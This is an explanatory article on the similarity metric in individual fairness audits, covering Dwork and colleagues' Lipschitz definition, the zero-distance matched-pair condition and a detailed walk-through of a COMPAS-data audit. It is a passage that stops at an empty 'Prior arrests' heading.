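# Choosing the similarity metric for individual fairness audits

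## Individual fairness and why it needs a distance between people

Individual fairness requires a decision system to treat similar people similarly. It is one of the main definitions of fairness that computer scientists apply to automated decisions about loans, jobs, university places and criminal defendants. Nobody can check whether a lender meets this requirement without first deciding how similar its applicants are to one another. Researchers express that decision as a distance between people, which is a number that is small when two people should get much the same treatment and large when they need not.

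The systems being audited are decision models, programs that take in a description of a person and return a decision, or a score that someone else uses to make one. They are usually fitted to past cases by machine learning. The description is the person's record, and each entry in it is a feature. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) lists the usual features for each area of use. A lending model takes in credit history, income, employment status and the size and purpose of the loan, but commonly also age, gender and marital status. A model that predicts reoffending takes in the number of arrests, the type of crime, address and income. Some features are sensitive attributes, characteristics such as race or gender that should not change the decision, either by law or in the auditor's judgement. The auditor may be a regulator, an outside researcher or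 a team inside the company.

Most fairness checks compare groups. A lender satisfies statistical parity between men and women if it approves both at the same rate, and equal opportunity if it approves the same share of the men and of the women who would in fact repay. These rates are easy to compute once the auditor knows everyone's group, and Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, report that group measures remain more common in deployed systems than individual ones. But group measures guarantee little to any one person. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, observes that under a group guarantee, someone who fares badly knows only that somebody in another group also fared badly, or that somebody in their own group fared well. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*,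 describe firms that interview enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but take less care to invite the best of them, so strong candidates lose their chance even though the interview rates look fair. Individual fairness compares pairs of people, so it can catch this case, provided that the distance places those candidates close to the equally strong ones who got interviews. The two approaches can also conflict, because if two groups differ in features that matter for the task, equal approval rates may force a lender to treat similar applicants differently. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) disagrees, arguing that both reflect the same moral concerns in principle and that real cases in which both apply and conflict are few.

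### The definition

The formal definition that most later work starts from also comes from Dwork and colleagues, and later authors usually date it to 2012, the year of its conference publication. For every pair of individuals x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

M is the decision model. For each individual x, M(x) is the set of probabilities the model assigns to the possible outcomes, for example "approve with probability 0.70, reject with probability 0.30". The similarity metric d(x, y) is the distance between two people, x and y, for the task at hand. D measures how differently the model treats them, as a distance between M(x) and M(y). The difference in treatment cannot exceed the difference between the people, a requirement mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition.

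Dwork and colleagues first consider total variation distance for D, which is half the sum, over all outcomes, of the absolute differences in probability. It runs from 0, when two people face identical chances, to 1, when no outcome is possible for both. With only two outcomes, it equals the gap between the two people's approval probabilities. Rothblum and Yona (2018) use this form in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, where they write the condition as |h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′), with h(x) as the probability of a yes.

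One pair is enough to see how the check works. Suppose that two loan applicants are at distance 0.10, and that the model approves one with probability 0.70 and the other with probability 0.55. Then

D = ½ (|0.70 − 0.55| + |0.30 − 0.45|) = 0.15.

Since 0.15 is larger than 0.10, the pair violates individual fairness. The lender could fix the violation by raising the lower probability to 0.60, by cutting the higher one to 0.65, or by any other change that leaves a gap of at most 0.10. But if the auditor had placed the same two applicants 0.20 apart, the original probabilities would have passed without any change by the lender.

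The condition sets only an upper limit on differences in treatment, so it never requires a model to treat dissimilar people differently. A model that gives everybody the same probability always satisfies it, even if that model is useless to a lender. Dwork and colleagues therefore pair the condition with the goal of finding, among all models that satisfy it, the one that minimizes the decision-maker's loss. An auditor can ignore the goal and use the condition alone. Dwork and colleagues mention this use and add that the distance may even be based on information that the model never receives.

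The condition is also strict because it must hold for every pair. *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* (John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha, 2020) contrasts this worst-case standard with group fairness, which uses averages. Under the worst-case standard, one bad pair anywhere among the possible inputs makes the model biased. This suits auditors, because they can prove a violation with just two records, their outputs and the distance between them. *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* (Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues) argues that any individual notion of fairness should have this property, so that every failure can be shown with finite evidence.

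The condition is most restrictive for models that return only yes or no. For them D is either 0 or 1, so any two people on opposite sides of the cut-off would have to be at the maximum distance of 1, even if their incomes differed by a dollar. Dwork and colleagues work with randomised decisions to avoid this, since probabilities can differ by small amounts. Rothblum and Yona loosen the condition further by adding a small slack to the permitted gap and letting a small share of randomly drawn pairs fail. With a slack of 0.05, the two loan applicants above would just pass. Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that particular individuals and very small groups may lose their protection as a result.

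### Metrics, pseudometrics and thresholds

In mathematics, a metric is a distance that is never negative, is the same in both directions, is zero only between a point and itself, and satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. A pseudometric meets the same conditions, except that two different points may be at distance zero.

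Fairness audits need that freedom to put two different people at distance zero. Yeom and Fredrikson (2020), in *Individual Fairness Revisited*, give the example of a hiring model that is individually fair under a distance of zero between any two applicants who differ only in race. Because D can be no larger than d, which is zero here, the model must give both applicants the same chance, so it does not use race directly. By the triangle inequality, two people at distance zero from each other are also equally far from any third person. Strictly speaking, such a distance is a pseudometric, but Yeom and Fredrikson call it a metric, following the convention in metric learning, the branch of machine learning that estimates distances from data.

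In a footnote, Dwork and colleagues require even less of d, only that it be non-negative and symmetric and that each person be at distance zero from themselves. They can drop the triangle inequality because total variation distance obeys it anyway. If x and y are 0.05 apart, and so are y and z, then the approval probabilities of x and z can differ by at most 0.10, even if the auditor set a larger distance between x and z.

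Another version of the definition replaces the sliding limit with two thresholds. John and colleagues call a model f individually fair if, for every pair of inputs with d(x, x′) ≤ ε, the outputs satisfy D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ δ. The tolerance ε is the largest distance at which two people still count as similar, and δ is the largest difference in treatment the auditor will accept between them. For yes/no decisions, they set δ to zero, so similar people must get the same answer.

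This ε-δ version is not equivalent to the original condition, although Benítez-Peña and colleagues present it that way. John and colleagues attribute it to Dwork and colleagues. Any model that satisfies the original condition passes the ε-δ test as long as δ is at least as large as ε, but a model can pass the ε-δ test and fail the original condition. Suppose ε and δ are both 0.10. Two applicants at distance 0.02 with approval probabilities of 0.70 and 0.62 pass the ε-δ test, since their gap of 0.08 is within δ, but they fail the original condition, which allows a gap of only 0.02. Two applicants at distance 0.12 with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.50 also fail the original condition, but the ε-δ test does not apply to them because their distance exceeds ε. The ε-δ version is easier to explain and program, but the auditor has to defend a sharp line between similar and dissimilar people as well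 as the distance itself.

### Who sets the distance

Dwork and colleagues did not supply a metric. They expected that a regulator would typically impose one or a civil rights organisation would propose one, and they wanted it to be public and open to discussion and continual refinement. Because they distrusted the company that makes the decisions, they would let it choose its commercial aim but not who counts as similar. Companies with different aims can still use the same metric. For example, one advertiser may look for customers with good credit and another for customers with poor credit, and both can use the same distances in creditworthiness. Ideally, the metric would capture who is truly similar for the task. Failing that, Dwork and colleagues would accept the best approximation on which society can agree.

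"Fairness Through Awareness" also argues that institutions already use metrics, even if they don't call them that. Lenders have credit scores, and some colleges combine test scores with grades. A more intriguing precedent was AALIM, a cardiology project that used heart sounds, echo videos and ECGs to help physicians find earlier patients similar to the current one. It did not yet produce the kind of distance that the definition of individual fairness needs.

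The credit score has two weaknesses as a precedent for a similarity metric. Dwork and colleagues remark that a single score reads more naturally as a measure of quality than of similarity. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum, in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, raise the more serious worry that the scores may encode past discrimination. If they do, a lender can keep every difference in treatment within the difference in scores and still perpetuate that discrimination. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) makes the general point that the definition shifts responsibility for fairness from the model to the metric, and that a model can satisfy the definition and still discriminate if the metric draws on sensitive attributes, even indirectly.

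Dwork and colleagues called justifying the availability of a metric "one of the most challenging aspects of our framework". Later critics suspect that the challenge is more than practical. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) notes that agreeing on a metric would itself seem to require solving a non-trivial problem in fairness. Fleisher similarly argues in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* that deciding which features are relevant depends on prior moral judgements about what fairness requires, so the definition cannot tell anyone what fairness is without circularity. He adds that some moral values may have no common measure, in which case no single number could represent how similar two people are. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) describes similarity between people as "an essentially contested construct", one that reasonable people understand in several ways depending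 on context.

These objections are strong reasons to doubt that a metric can be neutral. They are weaker against an audit whose author publishes the metric and admits that it is a judgement, since other people can then dispute it. Yeom and Fredrikson build on a related idea, that assessing a proposed metric may be easier than inventing one. They start from the model and work out the tightest metric under which it would count as fair. For a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results, the tightest metric in the family of weighted distances they consider weights each feature by the size of its coefficient. People can then examine and argue about the weights, but somebody still has to decide which ones are acceptable.

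In practice, people have rarely agreed on a metric. *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) described the need for a task-specific metric as the main practical barrier to adoption, and Ilvento wrote a year later that this need had prevented people from using individual fairness in practice. Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues wrote in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) that they knew of no widely accepted metric for most tasks. Olson, Deng and colleagues still describe obtaining the metric as the bottleneck in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026).

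The choice of distance formula can change the result of an audit. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) measures individual fairness under different distance formulas in two simulated settings. The results barely changed in job hiring, but in fraud detection one formula gave a noticeably different measure of the system's fairness. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) calls the choice of distance "hardly trivial" and says that it generally requires deep knowledge of the field. An auditor checking a hiring or lending model may well have that knowledge but, for most tasks, lacks a distance that the company, the regulator and the rejected applicants would all accept.

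## Why auditors start with records that differ only in race or gender

An auditor without an agreed distance can still require that any proposed distance be zero between two records that differ only in race, gender or another sensitive attribute. Two such records are a matched pair, and this requirement is the zero-distance condition. The model must then give both records in a matched pair the same probabilities. The condition leaves every other distance open, so a lender and a civil rights organisation can both accept it even if they disagree about how much a missed payment should count.

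To audit on this requirement alone, the auditor can use the zero/infinity metric, which puts matched pairs at distance zero and all other pairs at infinite distance. An infinite distance permits any difference in treatment, so only a matched pair can produce a violation. Xue, Yurochkin and Sun (2020) used this metric in *Auditing ML Models for Individual Bias and Unfairness* to audit models that predict reoffending. Earlier work by Lohia and colleagues, mentioned by Yeom and Fredrikson, also counts two people as similar if and only if they differ only in the protected attribute. If the auditor measures differences in treatment by total variation distance, which never exceeds 1, a distance of 1 also permits any difference. *Fairness Under Composition* calls a metric of zeros and ones trivial, but adds that it may still contain significant information about which pairs are equivalent.

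### What a violation proves

An auditor who finds a violation under the zero/infinity metric can call the model unfair without knowing the right metric, as long as the right metric satisfies the zero-distance condition. The proof is short. Write d₀ for the zero/infinity metric, and let d be any metric that satisfies the condition. If x and y are a matched pair, both distances are zero. If they are two different records that do not match, d₀(x, y) is infinite and d(x, y) cannot be larger. So for every pair,

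d(x, y) ≤ d₀(x, y).

Now suppose that the model M is unfair under d₀. Then for some pair

D(M(x), M(y)) > d₀(x, y) ≥ d(x, y),

and the same pair makes M unfair under d. Yeom and Fredrikson state the general rule behind this: a model that is fair under one metric is also fair under any metric whose distances are all at least as large.

A model that passes under d₀ can still fail under d. It treats matched pairs equally, but d may also limit how differently it can treat pairs that d₀ leaves free, and the model may break those limits. An auditor who assumes only the zero-distance condition cannot call such a model unfair, because d₀ satisfies that condition and the model is fair under d₀. Calling it unfair would require a further assumption about who is similar.

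With matched pairs, the auditor also doesn't have to defend a choice of scale. *Statistical inference for individual fairness* (Maity, Xue and colleagues, 2021) multiplies the distance by a constant L, which sets how quickly treatment may change as people become less alike. The choice of L doesn't matter for matched pairs, because the distance between the two records is zero. Under the more lenient ε-δ version of the definition, a matched pair falls within every tolerance ε, but the model may still treat the two records differently by up to δ. The auditor therefore has to find a gap larger than δ to show a violation.

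### Two senses of "conservative"

People could reasonably call it conservative either to overestimate distances or to underestimate them, because each policy rules out one kind of error. If the two loan applicants in the earlier example are truly 0.10 apart, an auditor who puts them at 0.20 will miss violations with gaps between 0.10 and 0.20, but will never make a false accusation, because any gap this auditor flags is larger than 0.20. An auditor who puts them at 0.05 will wrongly flag a gap of 0.08, but any gap that passes is at most 0.05, so this auditor will never certify an unfair gap as fair.

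Ilvento errs toward underestimating distances to avoid false certificates. She observes that individual fairness only requires that distances not be overestimated, and she defines a submetric as a distance that never exceeds the true one by more than a small error α. A model that is fair under the submetric is fair under the true metric, apart from that error. A metric that puts everybody at distance zero meets this definition, but as Räz (2022) points out in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, it forces the model to give everybody the same prediction. Ilvento therefore also asks how many pairs keep a reasonable fraction of their true distance.

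The zero/infinity metric is conservative in the opposite way, since it overestimates distances as much as the zero-distance condition allows. It suits an auditor who wants accusations that hold up, but it is a poor basis for a company to certify its own model. It prevents only false accusations that come from mistakes about the metric. An auditor who estimates a model's behaviour from a sample can still make a false accusation by chance, and Maity and colleagues designed their tests to limit how often that happens.

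### Three loan applicants

Suppose a lender's model uses race and postcode along with the usual financial features. Applicants P and Q differ only in race, and the model approves P with probability 0.70 and Q with probability 0.60. Applicant R differs from Q only in postcode and gets 0.40. The auditor tests all three pairs under the zero/infinity metric, and then under a metric that also ignores postcode, so that records differing only in race, postcode or both are at distance zero and all others are infinitely far apart. Later the lender removes race from the model. P and Q now both get 0.65, and R still gets 0.40.

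| Pair | Differ in | Zero/infinity distance | Distance ignoring postcode | Gap with race in the model | Gap with race removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | race | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Q and R | postcode | ∞ | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| P and R | race and postcode | ∞ | 0 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

With race in the model, the zero/infinity metric gives one violation, between P and Q. The metric that ignores postcode gives three, including that one, as the proof requires. Once the lender removes race, the model passes under the zero/infinity metric, but two pairs, Q and R and P and R, still violate the metric that ignores postcode. The gap between Q and R has grown from 0.20 to 0.25 because the change helped Q but not R.

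The auditor cannot tell from these numbers whether the lender treats R unfairly. Postcode might be a proxy, which is a non-sensitive feature that carries information about a sensitive attribute. It would be a proxy for race if most people in R's area were of one race and few people elsewhere were of that race. But postcode might also help to predict repayment, for example through local house prices if the applicant's home secures the loan. An auditor who wants to report the gap between Q and R has to argue that postcode should not count, which was not necessary for the gap between P and Q.

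### Why a blind model always passes

The lender's second model is blind, meaning it does not receive the sensitive attribute as an input. Any blind model passes under the zero/infinity metric because its output depends only on the non-sensitive features, which are the same for both records in a matched pair. Conversely, a model that passes on every possible matched pair gives the same output whatever race or gender the record contains, so it behaves like a blind model even if race is among its inputs.

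Researchers call this standard fairness through unawareness. A company can meet it just by withholding the attribute. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives the example of leaving gender and ethnicity off résumés, but judges the standard generally insufficient because a model can pick up the missing information from features such as location. The matched-pair check is informative only when the model might be using the attribute, because if the company has already shown that race is not an input, the auditor knows the result in advance.

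If the auditor looks only at real applicants, a model can pass without being blind. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) notes that there may be no two people with the same non-sensitive features. A lender's files might then contain no matched pairs, and a model that uses race would pass. Räz proves a similar result for the metric that puts any two different records at distance 1. If the features are rich enough to identify every individual, every model satisfies individual fairness under that metric. The zero/infinity metric avoids this problem only when there are matched pairs, so the auditor has to create them by taking a record, changing the race or gender, and submitting both versions to the model.

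### Which discriminatory practices the check catches

Dwork and colleagues end "Fairness Through Awareness" with a "Catalog of Evils", an informal list of six practices they want to prevent. The simplest is explicit discrimination, in which the decision-maker checks whether a person belongs to a group and gives its members a worse outcome. The zero-distance condition rules this out. The lender's first model gave Q a lower chance than P only because of race, and one matched pair was enough to show it.

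Redundant encoding lets a model replace an explicit test for a protected attribute with another that is, in practice, essentially equivalent. Dwork and colleagues present it as a successful attack on what they call "fairness through blindness". In their Facebook example, deleting a user's sex and the sex the user is interested in almost surely does not hide homosexuality, because a study known as "Gaydar" found that the preferences of a man's male friends could predict his own. If an auditor changes only the deleted fields, the data about friends and the model's output stay the same, so the check misses the encoding, which the company may not know about either.

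The check also misses redlining, the practice of denying or limiting financial services in certain neighbourhoods, generally because the residents are people of colour or poor. The two records in a matched pair have the same address, so the lender rejects both or neither. Dwork and colleagues list a broader version in which the decision-maker refuses to serve any segment of the population where the group is over-represented, even if it is not a majority there. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population but 30% of the customers of one chain of shops. If a lender turns away everybody who shops there, about 30% of the people rejected for that reason will belong to the group, three times its share of the population. Every matched pair still passes, because both records show the same shopping history.

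The last two practices are harder to classify. In a self-fulfilling prophecy, the decision-maker deliberately chooses weak candidates from a group so that their poor results seem to justify discrimination later. A less malicious company might choose members at random and get a bad record for the group by accident. Suppose a lender approves weak applicants from one group but holds everyone else to the normal standard. A weak applicant from that group then has a better chance than the matched applicant from outside it. The check catches this because an unjustified advantage violates the condition as much as a disadvantage does. But if the lender approves weak applicants from one postcode instead, the check misses it.

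In reverse tokenism, a bank that has refused someone a loan because of their group defends itself by pointing to an obviously better-qualified applicant from outside the group whom it also refused. Dwork and colleagues call this second person a token rejectee. The defence is irrelevant in a matched-pair audit, though it might be convincing in a group comparison or a newspaper. The auditor compares the complainant with a record that is identical except for group, and if the bank approves that record, the violation stands however many strong applicants the bank has refused. However, the audit does not protect the token rejectee, because it does not compare them with equally strong applicants from their own group, whom the bank may have accepted.

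A fuller metric can rule out more than the zero-distance condition does. Dwork and colleagues argue that the right distances would remove redundant encodings, and with them redlining, and would prevent arbitrary choices among members of the same group. But they also show how individual fairness can fail to prevent harm under a metric that seems reasonable. In their example, a group makes up 10% of the population, and the metric, which follows something correlated with credit scores, splits everyone into two distant clusters. Nine-tenths of the group falls in the low-scoring cluster, alongside an equal number of other people. An advertiser hostile to the group can show that whole cluster a message designed to drive customers away. It then loses 90% of the group but only 10% of everyone else, while treating similar people identically. Räz adds that a company can start from a fair score and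 reverse the ranking within a band where one group is concentrated, so that the group's weaker members come out ahead of its stronger ones, without increasing the gap between any two people. So other metrics can also permit harm, though the zero-distance condition is weaker than any other metric that satisfies it.

### Why auditors accept such a weak check

One reason auditors start with these records is that people tend to agree on how to treat them, while fuller metrics have rarely won agreement. Mukherjee and colleagues assume that in many areas people agree about what is fair more than they disagree, and they propose building the points of agreement into the metric. They learn distances from data, but assigning zero distance to records that differ only in race or gender is the most cautious way to apply the same idea. Many people who disagree about how to treat postcodes accept that changing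 the race on an otherwise identical application should not change the outcome.

The check is also simple. Xue and colleagues chose the zero/infinity metric for the "simplicity and interpretability of the analysis". The result is easy to explain to a judge or a journalist: the lender gave this applicant a 60% chance and would have given the same applicant 70% with another race on the form. If the audit used a metric with twenty weighted features, the lender could dispute the weights. The zero/infinity metric has no weights to dispute, though the lender can still challenge the model's outputs or the principle itself.

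Finally, the auditor needs no data or expertise about the field to set the distance. Maity and colleagues describe two usual sources of a metric, a subject expert or a learning method applied to data, and an outside auditor may have neither. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (2026) reports that auditors without a task-specific metric commonly compare each person with their nearest neighbours in the data instead. But finding nearest neighbours still requires deciding how much a year of employment counts relative to a thousand dollars of income. Matched pairs don't require that decision, so the auditor needs only a list of sensitive attributes and the ability to submit records to the model.

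Work on hiring software raises the same practical concern. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes neutralising the features that act as proxies for protected attributes and measuring whether a particular decision changes. It presents this as a narrower question that needs "neither a similarity metric nor a causal model, only query access". The procedure itself needs no more than that, but the auditor still has to choose which features count as proxies. Requiring the decision to stay the same when those features are neutralised assumes that records differing only in them are similar, which is a stronger assumption than the zero-distance condition.

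### The case against distance zero

Some researchers reject this condition. In *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024) assume that changing someone's protected class is "too large of a change" for the two records to count as similar. They study models that satisfy equalised odds, a group measure that requires equal approval rates across groups, both among people who would repay and among people who would default. To meet this requirement, a lender may set different cut-offs and approval probabilities for each group. Changing an applicant's race then subjects the applicant to different cut-offs and probabilities, which is the reason they give for not treating the two records as similar.

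This is a weak argument about who is similar, because it infers a difference between two applicants from the lender's different treatment of them, and the auditor wants to know whether that treatment is justified. Small and colleagues state it as a working assumption and do not defend it at length. They are also uneasy about some of its consequences. In their loan example, some white applicants have a 50% chance of approval and some Black applicants a 97.2% chance, and nobody in the other group can get the same odds, which they call a further kind of unfairness. But their assumption exposes a real conflict, because a lender that uses separate cut-offs to equalise error rates will usually fail a matched-pair check. Anyone who thinks those cut-offs are justified has to give up the zero-distance condition, at least for that lender.

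Dwork and colleagues offer better reasons for doing so. They consider a version of their framework that requires equal outcomes between groups and relaxes the limit on pairs from different groups, which include every matched pair. They note that information about distances between people in different groups may be less reliable than information about distances within a group. They also describe a philosophy of affirmative action that treats records as misleading because unequal access to resources has left some people's potential undeveloped, so applicants with identical records may differ in potential.

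The sensitive attribute can also change what another feature means. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* gives the example of a school that wants to recruit students who like maths for its maths team but knows only their majors. In one group, students who like maths are steered towards economics, and in the other towards engineering. Two economics students from different groups are a matched pair, but the one from the first group is much more likely to enjoy the maths team. A metric that captured similarity for this task would place them some distance apart, and a model that ignored group membership would recruit the wrong people from one of the groups. If the school's model treats the two students differently, the auditor has shown that it uses group membership, but not yet that it is unfair.

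## COMPAS data: an audit that compares only matched pairs

Xue and colleagues ran their audit with the zero/infinity metric on data from the controversy over COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that rates a person's risk of reoffending from one to ten. In *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported that such software was biased against Black people. ProPublica analysed data from 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The Wisconsin Supreme Court summarised the main finding in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016): the tool was far more likely to overrate the risk of Black defendants than of white ones. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, disputes this.

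Xue and colleagues trained their own models on the COMPAS data and audited those, not COMPAS itself. In their abstract, they nevertheless claim to reveal gender and racial biases in Northpointe's instrument, which the experiment cannot show. COMPAS does not take race as an input, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* A matched-pair audit of the real tool could therefore find violations only through gender.

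An audit of the real tool would also need Northpointe's cooperation or a court order, because the company treats its scoring method as a trade secret. In *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), a case about the tool's treatment of young offenders, a federal court in New York let an expert inspect COMPAS's training data, but under strict confidentiality.

### The data and the statistic

Each record in the audit gives a defendant's race, gender, age group (under 25, 25 to 45, over 45), number of prior crimes (none, one to three, more than three) and type of charge, along with whether the defendant later reoffended. The analysis compares Black and white men and women, so every record has three counterparts that share all its other features. Xue and colleagues trained each model on 70% of the data, audited it on the remaining 30%, and averaged the results over 50 repetitions. The repetitions show how much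 the results vary by chance within this dataset, but not whether they would hold in another county.

The test statistic measures how much an auditor could raise a model's error rate by replacing people with similar people. The loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, so the average loss is the error rate. The auditor may swap any record for another with the same actual outcome, but the average squared distance between original and replacement records must stay within a small limit. The statistic is the highest error rate the auditor can reach minus the original one. If the model treats similar people alike, swaps within this limit cannot raise the error rate much. Xue and colleagues call this the FaiTH statistic, for "Fair Transport Hypothesis", because the general version moves probability from one kind of record to another.

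The zero/infinity metric makes the calculation much simpler. Swapping a record for one of its three counterparts is free, and every other swap costs infinitely much, so the budget no longer matters. The auditor can pick the worst version of each record separately. For n records, with features xᵢ, actual outcomes yᵢ and loss ℓ, the statistic becomes

(1/n) Σᵢ [ max ℓ(x′, yᵢ) − ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ) ],

where x′ ranges over the original record and its three counterparts. Each term in the sum is 0 or 1. If the model is already wrong about someone, the loss cannot rise, and the term is 0. If the model is right and gives all three counterparts the same prediction, the term is also 0. The term is 1 only when the model is right about the person as recorded and would be wrong about at least one counterpart. The statistic is therefore the share of all records that the model classifies correctly but would misclassify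 after some change of race, gender or both.

This example illustrates the count with ten invented records. Suppose a model gives each defendant points for age, prior crimes and charge, then adds one point for men and one for Black defendants. It predicts that defendants with four or more points will reoffend.

| Record | Defendant | Points before race and gender | Total points | Predicted to reoffend | Reoffended | Could a change of race or gender alter the prediction? | Counts towards the statistic |
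|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black man | 5 | 7 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 2 | Black man | 2 | 4 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 3 | White man | 3 | 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | White woman | 3 | 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | White woman | 0 | 0 | no | no | no | no |
| 6 | Black woman | 2 | 3 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 7 | White man | 1 | 2 | no | no | no | no |
| 8 | Black man | 4 | 6 | yes | no | no | no |
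| 9 | White woman | 4 | 4 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 10 | Black woman | 1 | 2 | no | yes | no | no |

The model misclassifies four of the ten records. It classifies records 3 and 6 correctly, but it would wrongly clear the defendant in record 3 if that defendant were a white woman, and wrongly flag the defendant in record 6 if she were a Black man. With those two changes, the error rate rises from 0.4 to 0.6, so the statistic is 0.2.

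Changing race or gender also changes the model's predictions for records 2 and 4, but the statistic leaves them out because the original predictions were wrong and the change corrects them. A matched pair with different predictions violates the zero-distance condition regardless of which prediction is right, so the statistic understates how often race and gender affect the model's predictions.

It also leaves out any change in probability that does not cross the cut-off. A logistic regression, the main model in the audit, adds up the weighted features and converts the total into a probability. If race has any weight, changing a defendant's race always changes the probability. Xue and colleagues conclude that their model treated people aged 25 to 45, and those with one to three prior crimes, fairly. This holds for yes/no predictions, but an auditor who applied the original definition to the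 probabilities would find violations in those groups too.

### What the audit found

Xue and colleagues failed a model if the lower end of the statistic's 95% confidence interval was above a threshold of 0.0365, meaning that chance in the sample was unlikely to explain the excess. They estimated the intervals with resampling methods designed for a statistic that can behave irregularly under other metrics. Under the zero/infinity metric, the statistic for a given model is an ordinary proportion, so the textbook margin of error would be enough.

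The audit covered a plain logistic regression, three models built to reduce differences between groups, and a regularised logistic regression, which penalises large weights. The table gives averages over the 50 runs. The last two columns show the size of the gaps between groups, ignoring direction, and zero is ideal.

| Model | Statistic | Lower confidence bound | Accuracy | Statistical parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
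|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Reweighting | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Learned fair representations | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Regularised logistic regression | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

The plain logistic regression fails the audit. Its statistic of 0.06 means that 6% of the audited defendants got a correct prediction that would have been wrong if their race or gender had been different. The model's predictions are correct for two-thirds of defendants overall. If the same is true for the defendants whose prediction depends on race or gender, then they make up about 9% of all those audited.

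Xue and colleagues also looked at who these people were. In the run they describe, the model correctly predicted that 31 Black men and 19 white men over 45 would reoffend, but it would have wrongly cleared all 50 if they had been white women, and four of them if they had been Black women. It also correctly cleared some young white defendants and Black women whom it would have flagged if they had been Black men. An auditor can give a company this kind of detail without handing over the audit data.

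### Why the group-fairness methods did worse

All three group-fairness methods narrowed the gaps between groups, and all three had a higher statistic than the plain model's 0.06, though the evidence of an increase is strong for only two. Adversarial debiasing, which trains a model so that a second model cannot predict the protected attribute from its outputs, tripled the statistic, and reweighting raised it to 0.15. Learned fair representations, which transforms the features to hide the protected attribute, raised it only to 0.07, and its results had a spread of 0.05 between runs, so the difference means little.

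Xue and colleagues found a large weight on race in the reweighted model, probably because of how reweighting works. It makes some training cases count more than others so that Black and white defendants reoffend at the same rate in the weighted data, but it doesn't change their other features, which still differ. Suppose that 60% of Black defendants and 40% of white defendants have prior crimes, and that a model without race predicts a 60% chance of reoffending for people with prior crimes and 30% for everyone else. Its average prediction is 0.48 for Black defendants and 0.42 for white defendants. A logistic regression that includes race and has no penalty on its weights will exactly match each group's average in the weighted data, where the averages are equal, so its race weight cancels the difference. Black defendants then get lower predictions than white defendants with the same record.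 Xue and colleagues do not report the direction of the race weight, but the method would normally produce this one.

Reweighting improved the group measures by treating matched pairs differently. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the same record means the same thing for both defendants. Someone who thinks that police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct could argue that a Black defendant with three prior arrests resembles a white defendant with two, and that the race weight corrects for this. The zero-distance condition rules out that argument by assumption. The audit therefore shows a conflict between group measures and one particular metric, not that group and individual fairness must always conflict.

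### The model that passed still uses race

The regularised logistic regression was the only model that passed. Its penalty pushes weights towards zero, and a strong enough penalty removes some features altogether. Xue and colleagues tried a range of penalties, kept those with which the model passed the fairness test on a separate part of the data, and chose the one with the fewest errors. The selected model dropped gender and kept six variables: any prior crimes, more than three prior crimes, race, age over 45, age under 25 and a lesser charge.

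A model that uses race can pass this test because the threshold allows some violations. A model blind to both attributes would have scored exactly zero, but the audit does not include one, so it does not show how much accuracy a model would lose without them. The loss may well be small, since the regularised model was only one percentage point less accurate than the plain one.

Xue and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0365 because they wanted a model's errors to increase by no more than the error rate already present in the criminal justice system. They took the figure from Wikipedia, as the midpoint of various studies' estimates of the share of US prisoners who are innocent. They acknowledge that there is no general recipe for choosing a threshold and that it reflects the auditor's tolerance.

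This choice of threshold is hard to defend. The share of prisoners who are innocent concerns past crimes, while the statistic concerns predictions of future ones. Courts also try to prevent wrongful convictions, so their frequency is a poor measure of how much unequal treatment a new tool should be allowed to add. Still, going by the rounded averages, the plain model fails and the regularised one passes at any threshold between about 0.01 and 0.05. At a threshold of zero, which the zero-distance condition implies, all five models fail.

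Xue and colleagues prove a limit on how far errors in the metric can shift the statistic, but they assume finite distances, so the proof does not cover the zero/infinity metric.

### Prior arrests

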